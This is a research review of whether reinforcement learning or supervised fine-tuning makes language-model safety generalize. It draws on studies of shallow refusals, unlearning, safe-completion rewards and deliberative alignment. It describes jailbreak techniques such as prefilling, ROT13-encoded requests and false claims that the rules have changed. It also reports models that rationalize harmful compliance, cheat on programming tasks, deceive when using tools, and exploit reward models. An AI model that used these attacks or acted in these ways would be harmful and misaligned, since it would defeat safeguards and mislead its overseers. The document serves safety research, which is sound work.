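Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity. They trained two Qwen models on 47,000 mathematics problems with each method, and RL outscored SFT on all eight benchmarks for both models. Sometimes RL did better because it largely preserved an ability that SFT damaged. On a commonsense test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT.

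To compare the networks, they used a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of two models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature $k$ they computed

$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W_k^{\mathrm{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert W_k^{\mathrm{start}}\rVert_1 + \lVert W_k^{\mathrm{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

where $W_k$ is the vector that the feature contributes to each model's activity. A value of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, 1 that it exists only after training, and 0 that training removed it. Most features stayed near 0.5 under both methods. SFT, however, created many features close to 1 and removed a fair number of old ones, while RL did little of either. SFT's new features also settled early, while RL's kept changing until late in training.

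This agrees with the earlier evidence that RL stays closer to the starting model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The answers used for SFT came from a larger model, and the SFT learning rate was fifty times RL's. SFT also ran for only one pass over the data, when Ren and colleagues still found weak transfer.

Shi and colleagues then picked out 50 features in the smaller model that seemed to support transfer. They tested these features on questions that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right. Switching the features off made the RL model get 14% to 46% of these questions wrong, depending on the benchmark. Boosting them in the starting model fixed 21% to 38%. Shi and colleagues conclude that these features control generalization. But a model that has picked the wrong one of four options will be right a third of the time if it switches to another at random,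 so one would want to see the same test on randomly chosen features before accepting this conclusion.

### From card games to refusals

Better reasoning doesn't automatically lead to better refusals. Ren and colleagues also tested their SFT models on 300 harmful requests. Although the training data contained only mathematics, the attack success rate rose substantially in all three models tested. When they removed the long reasoning from the training data but kept the same problems and final solutions, safety declined much less.

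The trained models often produced a reason to comply, such as that the request was "for educational purposes", and then complied. A phrase detector found this pattern in 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles, and that its own refusal had become one of them. Wide transfer of a skill can therefore reduce safety. Their comparison with GRPO covers only reasoning and general abilities, so RL on mathematics might erode refusals too.

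The card game also differs from refusal in who announces the rule. Chu and colleagues change the rule and state the new one in the prompt, so the model succeeds by following the prompt over its habits. In a jailbreak, the user falsely claims that the developer's rule has changed. A user might ask for the defamatory letter to an employer as a scene in a novel, and add that the usual restrictions don't apply to fiction. A model that adopts any rule stated in its prompt may write the letter. A model that keeps to its training habit will refuse, so the rigidity that caused failures in the navigation task would count as robustness here.

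Chu and colleagues' result therefore applies best to a narrower case, where a developer puts a safety policy in the system prompt and later revises it. The model then has to follow a new written rule, and heavy SFT on answers under the old policy could plausibly make it ignore the revision. The experiment gives no basis for predicting which method would do better against an ordinary jailbreak.

Retries also change sides. In the card game, the model succeeds if any of its attempts is right. Against a persistent attacker, it succeeds only if all of them are. Suppose the model does the right thing on 90% of attempts, independently. Over five attempts, the chance of success is

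$$1-(1-0.9)^5 \approx 99.999\% \quad\text{for a card hand, but}\quad 0.9^5 \approx 59\% \quad\text{for refusing throughout.}$$

In deployment, no one tells a model that its answer was harmful and invites it to correct itself, so the condition closest to ordinary refusal is the one with a single check, where RL gained 0.48 points. Attackers also choose their prompts, whereas Chu and colleagues dealt hands at random. Average performance on random hands can improve without any improvement in the worst cases, which are the ones an attacker searches for.

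The theory has the same gap. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that RLHF's generalization error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in a set of features and that the training data cover those features well. A successful jailbreak is likely to be one that training did not cover, so the result may not apply to it.

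The reward also differs. A program can check an equation exactly, but a safety reward usually comes from a model that reads prose and makes mistakes, and RL can spread those mistakes as readily as good behaviour. Kirk and colleagues' work is closer to safety in this respect, because their reward model was also fallible. It agreed with human preferences on 75.8% of pairs of summaries for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles, which is encouraging, although the news articles weren't written to fool it.

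Part of the case for RL still holds. Kirk and colleagues remark that it is probably easier to spot toxic text than never to produce it. If so, a developer can score a model's answers to strange requests for which nobody has written a good refusal, and so train on a wider range of situations than a set of examples would cover. This argument requires a judge that is more reliable on unfamiliar requests than the model is, but it doesn't require an announced rule or a perfect reward. It supports SFT on the model's own filtered answers as much as it supports RL.

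The warning about narrow imitation also still holds. Training for a long time on one style of refusal may well produce a model that attends more to the style of a request than to its content. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that SFT can remedy this by using many varied answers from a model close to the one being trained. If RL changes a model less than SFT does, adding a new skill with RL may be less likely to erase the model's existing refusals, though that alone wouldn't extend them to new attacks.

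However, Hou and colleagues' recipe for matching RL doesn't transfer directly to safety, because it includes training on wrong answers. About 71% of their 138,000 answers were wrong, but copying them still helped, perhaps because a failed solution contains many correct steps. With only the 39,600 correct answers, SFT finished slightly behind RL. In safety training, the wrong answers are the defamatory letters, so copying them teaches the model to write such letters.

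## What does a penalty on harmful output teach that copied refusals do not?

RL can use a defamatory letter as an example of what to avoid, whereas imitation training can only use examples the model should copy. How much this helps on new requests depends on which part of an answer the penalty applies to and whether the model still writes enough bad answers to learn from.

### Two gradients

SFT on a copied refusal $y^*$ moves the model's parameters in the direction

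$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

GRPO samples $G$ answers and, leaving aside refinements such as the KL penalty, moves them in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Suppose the model opens its reply to the letter request with "I" (as in "I can't help") 75% of the time and with "Dear" 25%. These probabilities come from a score for each token. One SFT step on a refusal raises the score of "I" in proportion to 1 − 0.75 and lowers the score of "Dear" in proportion to 0.25. So SFT makes the letter less likely, but only at the token where it first differs from the refusal. In RL, the gradient has a term for every token of a letter the model samples, including the tokens of the false accusation.

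In the group of six refusals and two letters, the weight $A_i$ was about +0.58 for each refusal and −1.73 for each letter. If a share $p$ of the group is safe, each failure gets a weight of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Each failure therefore counts for more when failures are rarer. For example, a single letter among eight answers gets −2.65.

Groups in which all eight answers are refusals teach the model nothing, and they soon become the majority. When a model refuses 99% of the time, about 92% of its groups are all refusals. Kim and colleagues saw a related problem when they ran RL on harmful prompts alone. The reward quickly saturated and the written reasoning collapsed, because many short, harmless replies could get the maximum reward. Adding harmless prompts with a separate helpfulness reward gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal.

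The penalty is also imprecise. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that a single reward for the whole answer pushes most tokens in the same direction. Penalizing a letter makes "Dear" and "Yours sincerely" less likely along with the accusation. Over many samples, the pushes on words that are equally common in good and bad answers should roughly cancel out. This averaging has a less desirable effect on the later parts of harmful answers.

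### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal, because even a base model will usually continue one. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting the base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%.

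They then tried the reverse on the chat model, starting its reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer, an attack known as prefilling. The attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five such tokens and 57.0% with forty. The per-token KL divergence between the chat model and base model on harmful answers was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how answers began.

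Copied refusals make this outcome likely because people don't naturally write examples in which the speaker is halfway through a defamatory letter and then declines. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. If the starting model already gives the next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of its prediction there is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable, so with both SFT and DPO the model learns mainly from the opening.

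The proof assumes that the model is nearly certain of a refusal's later tokens, but the two Llama base models measured gave those tokens probabilities nearer 0.5, so the tokens still produce some gradient. That gradient doesn't train the model on what to do after "Dear Sir or Madam", because the later tokens always follow the opening of a refusal.

This evidence comes from particular models, including the old Llama 2. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding some refusal behaviour in a few places doesn't show that all of a model's safety is an added filter. Still, *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow refusals as the normal result of current safety training.

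### Why RL has the same problem

Llama 2's chat model still gave shallow refusals after both SFT and RLHF, so the penalty on harmful output did not prevent them. Qi and colleagues suggest that once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for what it would write after one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise finds that training concentrates on early tokens under SFT, RLHF and DPO.

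Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a theorem. Let $H_t$ be the harm to be expected from an answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(H_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The choice of token at position $t$ contributes to the expected gradient only if different choices lead to different amounts of expected harm. Suppose a letter has already made a false accusation, and nothing written afterwards could make it acceptable. The penalty still lowers the probability of the closing lines in each sampled letter, but because all possible closings are equally bad, these updates cancel on average.

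A toy model shows what happens when the model can still turn back. Let $q$ be the chance that it opens with the letter, and $c$ the chance that it then breaks off and declines before doing any harm. The expected harm is $q(1-c)$. Differentiating with respect to the log-odds of each choice gives

$$q(1-q)(1-c)\ \text{ for the opening},\qquad q\,c\,(1-c)\ \text{ for breaking off}$$

RL pushes $(1-q)/c$ times as hard on the opening as on the ability to recover, or 75 times as hard when $q = 0.25$ and $c = 0.01$. Two sampled letters have only a 2% chance of including one that breaks off. The push towards recovery also shrinks as the opening becomes rarer.

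Young concludes that shallow refusals are the optimal solution to the standard objective, so better optimization can't deepen them. That seems right when no later token can change whether the answer is judged harmful, but too strong when the model could still stop and refuse. The best policy for the RL objective multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, a result used to derive DPO. After a harmful opening, the odds of a safe ending should therefore rise by the same factor as the odds of a safe answer from the start. But RL would have to learn this from harmful openings, which the model has almost stopped writing.

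Starting training in the middle of a harmful answer helps. Young proposes penalizing the model for failing to produce a recovery word, such as "Sorry", after a harmful opening supplied to it. At full strength, a penalty of size $\mu$ adds $\mu$ to the log-odds of recovery, so $\mu = 5$ raises a 1% chance of recovering to 60%. Young offers theory but no experiment, though Qi and colleagues had already tried something similar with SFT. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the model to give the refusal immediately, and otherwise to give it after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer.

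| Attack on Llama 2's 7B chat model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix found by search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two attacks closely resemble the new training examples, but the last two do not, so the copied recoveries generalized to some extent. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. In training, the model imitated recoveries that followed harmful text, with no reward, no sampling and no penalty on the harmful text.

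A model that reasons before replying can consider the request before committing to an answer, which gives it more room to recover. *SAVeR²* (2026), which applies RL with verifiable rewards to a model's reasoning, reports that divergence from the starting model stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones. The *ShallowDefend* model writes an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond, and the change from training is spread over that assessment. Both results are encouraging, but divergence alone is weak evidence of depth. All positions share the same parameters, so changing the first tokens can also change later ones in ways unrelated to harm, as Young shows. Testing for depth requires starting the model on a harmful answer and checking whether it stops.

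A reward model can also rely too heavily on how an answer opens. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies mostly in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such comparisons might learn to recognize a polite opening more than a harmful letter, and RL would then do little to change what the model writes after the opening.

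### Staying close to the starting model

The other main argument for RL is that training a model on its own answers changes it less than copying does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's KL divergence from its starting version, measured on the new task, predicts how much of its old ability it loses. A curve fitted to this relationship explained 96% of the variation in that loss for a small image classifier and 71% for language models. Lambert quotes the classifier figure.

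Results from the same classifier show that the benefit isn't unique to RL. SFT forgot less than RL when it used the set of fully correct labels closest to the starting model. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* disputes part of this account because divergence did not always predict forgetting in its experiments. It agrees that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but rules out the explicit KL penalty as the main reason RL forgets less. In most settings, GRPO forgot about as little without the penalty as with it. In the paper's simulations, RL's advantage also depends on the starting model. If the model's probability has separate peaks for old and new behaviour, RL can move the new peak without moving the old one. With a single peak, copying forgot slightly less than RL.

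The paper's tests of forgetting include two collections of safety prompts, which makes them more relevant here than most. After training on instruction-following, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on other tasks fell by 27.8 points with SFT and 3.4 with GRPO. That average also covers mathematics and general knowledge, so it doesn't measure refusals alone. The result still supports using RL, or SFT on regularly refreshed answers, when adding a new skill to a model that already refuses well.

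When RL teaches new refusals, staying close to the starting model may favour a shallow solution. Suppose every answer that opens with "I" is safe and every answer that opens with "Dear" is harmful. The nearest safe model never opens with "Dear" and leaves every later prediction unchanged. If three quarters of the original answers were safe, its KL divergence from the original is 0.29, all of it from the first token. Young's analysis also implies that deeper safety requires more divergence. So although RL's closeness to its starting model is a good reason to expect less forgetting, it gives little reason to expect refusals to survive a new attack.

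### Penalties without online RL

If the benefit comes from making harmful text less likely, a fixed collection of bad answers might be enough to get it. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of those answers most directly. For each token of a bad answer, it adds $-\log(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}))$ to the loss, a term that is large when the model gives that token a high probability. Unlearning methods also train a model to become unable to produce certain text, usually alongside examples that preserve its other abilities. DPO lowers the probability of the bad answer only relative to that of the good one.

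*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes this relative comparison as underspecified. If training makes the refusal ten times less likely and the letter a hundred times less likely, the DPO loss improves, but the lost probability has gone to some third kind of answer, which may or may not be safe. In RL, the model would eventually sample that answer and get a score for it.

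Penalties on fixed data can still transfer to new questions. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) compared several unlearning methods with SFT and DPO on harmful questions not covered in training, with and without jailbreaks. It also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Unlearning made harmful answers improbable even for the unseen questions, and its attack success rates were well below those of SFT, which left harmful answers much more probable. Of two versions of DPO, the one that suppressed harmful answers less also had the higher attack success rate. This is good evidence that suppressing harmful text matters, although the methods also differ in other ways.

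*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It trains three base models with SFT, with SFT on refusals that include reasoning, and with ORPO, which adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the odds of a bad answer are too close to those of the good one. None of the methods samples new answers.

| Model and method | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Over-refusal on XSTest |
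|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
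| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On all three models, ORPO had lower attack success rates than plain SFT and refused fewer harmless requests, so its added safety didn't come from refusing indiscriminately. Reasoning did little against WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, but it nearly eliminated needless refusals on Gemma.

The training data were only partly matched. SFT used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety examples, while ORPO, which needs paired responses, used 11,179 prompts. ORPO may also have weakened the model. On four-option general-knowledge questions, the Llama model scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT. A weaker model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer useful ones. The three researchers also cite work by Janiak and colleagues in which ORPO's safety generalized worst among the methods compared. The results here support the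 penalty claim, but it probably doesn't hold in general.

Offline penalties can also suppress harmful tokens well past the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a version of DPO that introduces its training data in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers, this version suppressed unsafe tokens at nearly every position, and its total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO. It was also more robust to prefilling. Because DPO trains on complete harmful answers, it can penalize their later words even when the current model would never begin them. This is an advantage over RL, which trains only on what the model samples.

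Training on fresh samples from the model itself (on-policy data) may also help. *JPU* (2026) combined unlearning with on-policy data and had lower attack success rates than earlier unlearning methods in nearly every jailbreak test. But *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) found that purely on-policy methods did poorly at safety training on two Qwen2.5 base models, with GRPO doing worst. It attributes the poor results to flaws in the learned reward, which can drive a model towards degenerate refusals. On the larger model, mixing on-policy and fixed data often beat fixed data alone.

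So far, the results favour including harmful text in training, either to make the model less likely to produce it or to teach the model to recover from it. They provide weaker evidence that the current model must generate that text during training. Fresh sampling is better supported as a way to avoid forgetting, and it should help most when the fixed data lack the mistakes that the current model makes.

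### Rewarding safe help

A penalty also depends on what the scorer counts as harmful. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) changed the training target from refusing the right requests to giving a safe answer. The older approach asks the model to decide whether the user means harm, which works badly for dual-use requests, those with both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave specific figures in reply to a technically worded question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

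The new method builds on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's earlier way of training models to reason about a written safety policy, and has an SFT stage followed by an RL stage. In SFT, the model copies one of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that keeps to general guidance, or a refusal that suggests an alternative. In RL, the score for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = h_i \times s_i$$

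Here $s_i$ runs from 0 for a serious breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h_i$ measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative.

Suppose a user asks for a letter accusing a colleague of theft, and it isn't clear whether the theft happened. If the reward is helpfulness times safety, a letter with invented details might score $1 \times 0 = 0$, a flat refusal $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and a template for reporting facts and evidence $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. Adding the two scores instead would give the invented letter 1, close to the flat refusal's 1.1. With multiplication, a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward for being helpful.

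The product also lets the model keep learning from RL after it has stopped failing. Eight safe replies tie under a pass-or-fail safety reward, but under $h \times s$ they get different scores if some are more helpful than others. Training then improves helpfulness rather than safety. However, a very helpful answer with a slight violation, at $1.0 \times 0.8$, would beat the fully compliant template at 0.7. A model might also exploit errors in either score.

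To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models on a setup like that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One model had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, with the same architecture, pretraining, amount of safety training and other post-training data. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, collecting four answers to each prompt from each model. A reasoning model graded each answer for safety and helpfulness and classed each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious.

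In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. The study charts the dual-use gain but doesn't state its size. It does report a difference of 9 percentage points between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but these two released models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the difference can't be attributed to the new reward alone.

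In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was also more helpful. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, because they offered warnings and alternatives where the other model just refused. Gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small. Its unsafe answers tended to be less severe than the other model's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

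The automatic grader judged safety by OpenAI's policies, which could favour a model trained to follow them. Human reviewers did not see the policies, so their ratings are a useful check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30%. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers clearly unsafe.

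These results are fairly convincing evidence that the new target is better. But both models went through SFT and RL, and the SFT examples changed along with the reward. The study therefore compares two ideas of a good answer, and the gain could have come from either SFT or RL. The prompts also came from ordinary traffic and included no attacks optimized against either model. Training models on all four combinations of old and new SFT examples with old and new rewards would separate the effects of the two stages. A fifth model, trained only by SFT on its own answers with the highest $h \times s$, would show whether training toward the better target requires RL.

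## What have developers claimed about RL-trained safety, and on what evidence?

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have reported or suggested that RL makes models safer in ways that carry over to new situations. OpenAI has gone furthest, with an experiment in which RL on conversations about health made a model cheat less at programming. Most of this work compares one RL-trained model with another, or one whole training recipe with another, so it is weaker evidence about how RL compares with imitation than people might expect.

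### Anthropic's and Meta's early statements

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early source for the idea, describes how Anthropic built an assistant with RLHF. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better reply. Others tried to get harmful replies, for example by asking for help robbing a bank, and picked the more harmful one.

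Anthropic then compared an assistant trained on both kinds of data with one trained only on the helpfulness data. The purely helpful assistant was "far easier to red-team", meaning that crowdworkers could get harmful replies from it much more easily. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes the same result as a significant gain in harmlessness. Both assistants went through RLHF, but only one had data about harm, so the comparison shows that harmlessness data works. Anthropic didn't test SFT on refusals, which might have worked too.

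Bai and colleagues used almost no imitation, fine-tuning only by RL apart from a step called context distillation, which trains a model to act as if a fixed prompt came before every conversation. They contrast this with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had an SFT stage but, by their account, no training for harmlessness. So neither of these 2022 RLHF projects could have shown whether refusals learned through RL hold up better than those learned by imitation.

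The "robustness" experiments in the Anthropic paper test the reward model, not the assistant's resistance to attacks by users. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, ran RL against one and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit quirks in the training reward model.

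Red-teaming was a better test than a fixed list of prompts, since people could read the assistant's replies and try something else. But the testers were doing much the same job as the crowdworkers who produced the training data, so the test was hardly out-of-distribution. In that data, red-teamers kept choosing the more harmful reply, so their conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. But it may also have helped, because a model that starts from a conversation that has already gone wrong can practise recovering.

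Meta's paper on Llama 2 (2023) suggested that thorough RLHF may make a model more robust to jailbreaks, and cited Bai and colleagues in support. But the cited paper doesn't compare RLHF with SFT under attack. Llama 2's chat model can't show which method works better either, because it was trained with both, and its refusals still depended mostly on the first few tokens of its response.

### Deliberative alignment, step by step

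OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024), which describes the method behind the safety training of its o-series reasoning models, makes a more specific claim. It attributes the failures of earlier safety training to models having to answer immediately, however difficult the case, and having to infer the rules from labelled examples. In RLHF, a developer may use a written safety policy to decide which answers count as good, but the model being trained never sees the policy.

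The second complaint has some independent support. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* took models with ordinary refusal training, tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and found that they became much safer when they could write several answers and a selector kept the best one. The models were evidently able to answer safely, but refusal training did not make them do so reliably. The paper attributes this to superficial shortcuts the models learned from their training prompts.

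Deliberative alignment gives the model the text of the policy, in the following way:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It takes a prompt that raises a safety issue, such as the request for a defamatory letter, and puts the relevant part of its policy in the system prompt. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A judge model that can also see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
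4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and runs SFT on what remains. The model now has to produce the same reasoning without the policy in front of it, so it learns both what the policy says and how to apply it.
5. In the RL stage, the model answers safety prompts and the same judge, still with access to the policy, supplies the reward.

No person writes the reasoning or the answers. The helpful-only model generates the SFT text using a better prompt, and the judge checks it. The SFT stage is therefore quite different from copying somebody else's refusals. It is close to the arm of the matched comparison in which a model trains on a fixed set of its own approved answers.

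The two stages also differ in that SFT supervises the reasoning word by word, while RL mainly rewards the result. In the later safe-completion method, Yuan and colleagues gave both reward models only the prompt and the final reply, so the model being trained could change its reasoning in any way that led to better replies.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The user encodes the request with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and declines. The example suggests that reasoning could help refusals transfer by turning an unfamiliar string of letters into a kind of request the model can already handle.

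### What each stage contributed

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted the StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. The other models differ from o1 in many ways, including whether they reason before answering, so the comparison supports the claim about the training recipe as a whole but can't isolate the effect of RL.

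The experiments that removed parts of the training are more informative. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) conclude that supervising the reasoning "provides a strong prior" and that RL on outcomes then refines it. In other words, after SFT the model already tends to look for the relevant rule and reason from it, and RL makes it better at doing so. Yuan and colleagues later described the roles of SFT and RL in much the same way, with SFT instilling the right initial behaviour.

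Guan and colleagues report that deliberative alignment generalizes strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but they credit the method as a whole. They say imitation lays the foundation, and RL then improves on the results of SFT. This makes the paper hard to cite as proof that RL is what makes safety generalize, and it gives RL a much smaller role than the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" would suggest.

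Work outside OpenAI has tested the imitation stage alone. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) had AI agents deliberate over safety policies to produce reasoning and answers, then trained two open models on the results using only SFT. The training data contained no jailbreaks, but the safety gains transferred to StrongREJECT's jailbreak prompts. Mixtral responded safely to 51.09% of these prompts before the training, 67.01% after SFT on answers without reasoning, and 94.04% after SFT on answers with reasoning. The other model, Qwen, reached 95.39%. Most of Mixtral's improvement therefore came from including the reasoning in the training data.

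Despite that result, RL might still help against new jailbreaks, which may defeat a model that scores 94% on an old set. But claiming a large extra benefit requires direct evidence. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), SFT and GRPO with a policy-based reward produced average safety scores within about half a point of each other on three open models. Jin, Wu and colleagues also caution in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that few people have studied how well deliberative alignment works on open models, which typically reason less well than OpenAI's.

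The attacks in OpenAI's tests also favored o1. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary, points out that people designed those jailbreaks for models that don't reason about a policy first. The designers therefore had no reason to target that reasoning. An attacker who knows about it could try to plant a false exception to the policy or persuade the model that the request is legitimate. Success on old attacks tends to overstate how well a new method generalizes, because even attacks absent from the training data can be easy for a new kind of model to resist.

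### The beneficial-trait experiment

OpenAI's broadest evidence is *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026), which examined whether RL on good behaviour in a few settings would improve behaviour in others. The idea came from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated ways.

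They first chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm. They also chose 12 domains, including health, law, education and engineering. A language model then wrote realistic conversations to test a given trait in a given domain, each with a list of criteria for grading the reply.

In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about a supplement for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. A good reply plainly withdraws the claim and invents nothing to replace it. In another, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, but the change would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. A good reply finds a safer workaround, or updates a few robots that are charging and keeps a way to undo the change. The training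 rewards good judgment under pressure, which is a broader aim than refusing harmful requests, and neither of these cases calls for a flat refusal.

The main run replaced 5% of a standard RL data mixture with these conversations. The baseline started from the same model and used the same compute, but trained only on the standard data. Unsurprisingly, the trait-trained model scored higher on new conversations of the same type, 0.607 to the baseline's 0.406. The more interesting tests were 53 evaluations that other people or other OpenAI teams had built independently to measure deception, cheating, harmful advice and other failures. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

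Some of these gains appeared on tasks very different from the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not train the traits in tasks that use tools, yet the rate of misbehaviour on a test of deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. Most safety studies don't test this kind of transfer. The improvement is large, but the model still misbehaved in about two thirds of the test's cases.

Three further runs help to explain the gain. Each used the same 5% share, but changed the conversations or the reward.

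| Run | The 5% of data | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Main | All 12 domains, rewarded for the traits | Better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations |
| No health or science | The other domains, rewarded for the traits | Gains on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Health only | Health conversations, rewarded for beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations |
| Generic helpfulness | The main run's conversations, rewarded for helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

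The most striking results came from the health-only run, which had an average gain of 11.3 points, with 14 significant improvements and one significant loss. On programming tasks that can't be completed honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Its 3.7-point gain on a general misalignment test was not significant, although the paper's abstract lists general misalignment among the improvements.

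Recall of similar examples does not easily explain these results. A conversation about a supplement and a rigged programming task have little in common except that both give the model an incentive to make a false claim. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that this shared feature may explain the transfer and regard that possibility as part of their hypothesis. If a few general tendencies, such as honesty, affect behaviour in many areas, training them in one area should help in the others.

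The generic-helpfulness run is the best control in the study. It used the same conversations, algorithm and amount of training as the main run, and changed only what the reward favoured. The main run significantly improved 7 of 10 evaluations, but the control run did not reproduce those gains on the same evaluations. The improvement therefore came from rewarding good behaviour, and can't be explained by the prompts or RL alone.

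### How large is the gain?

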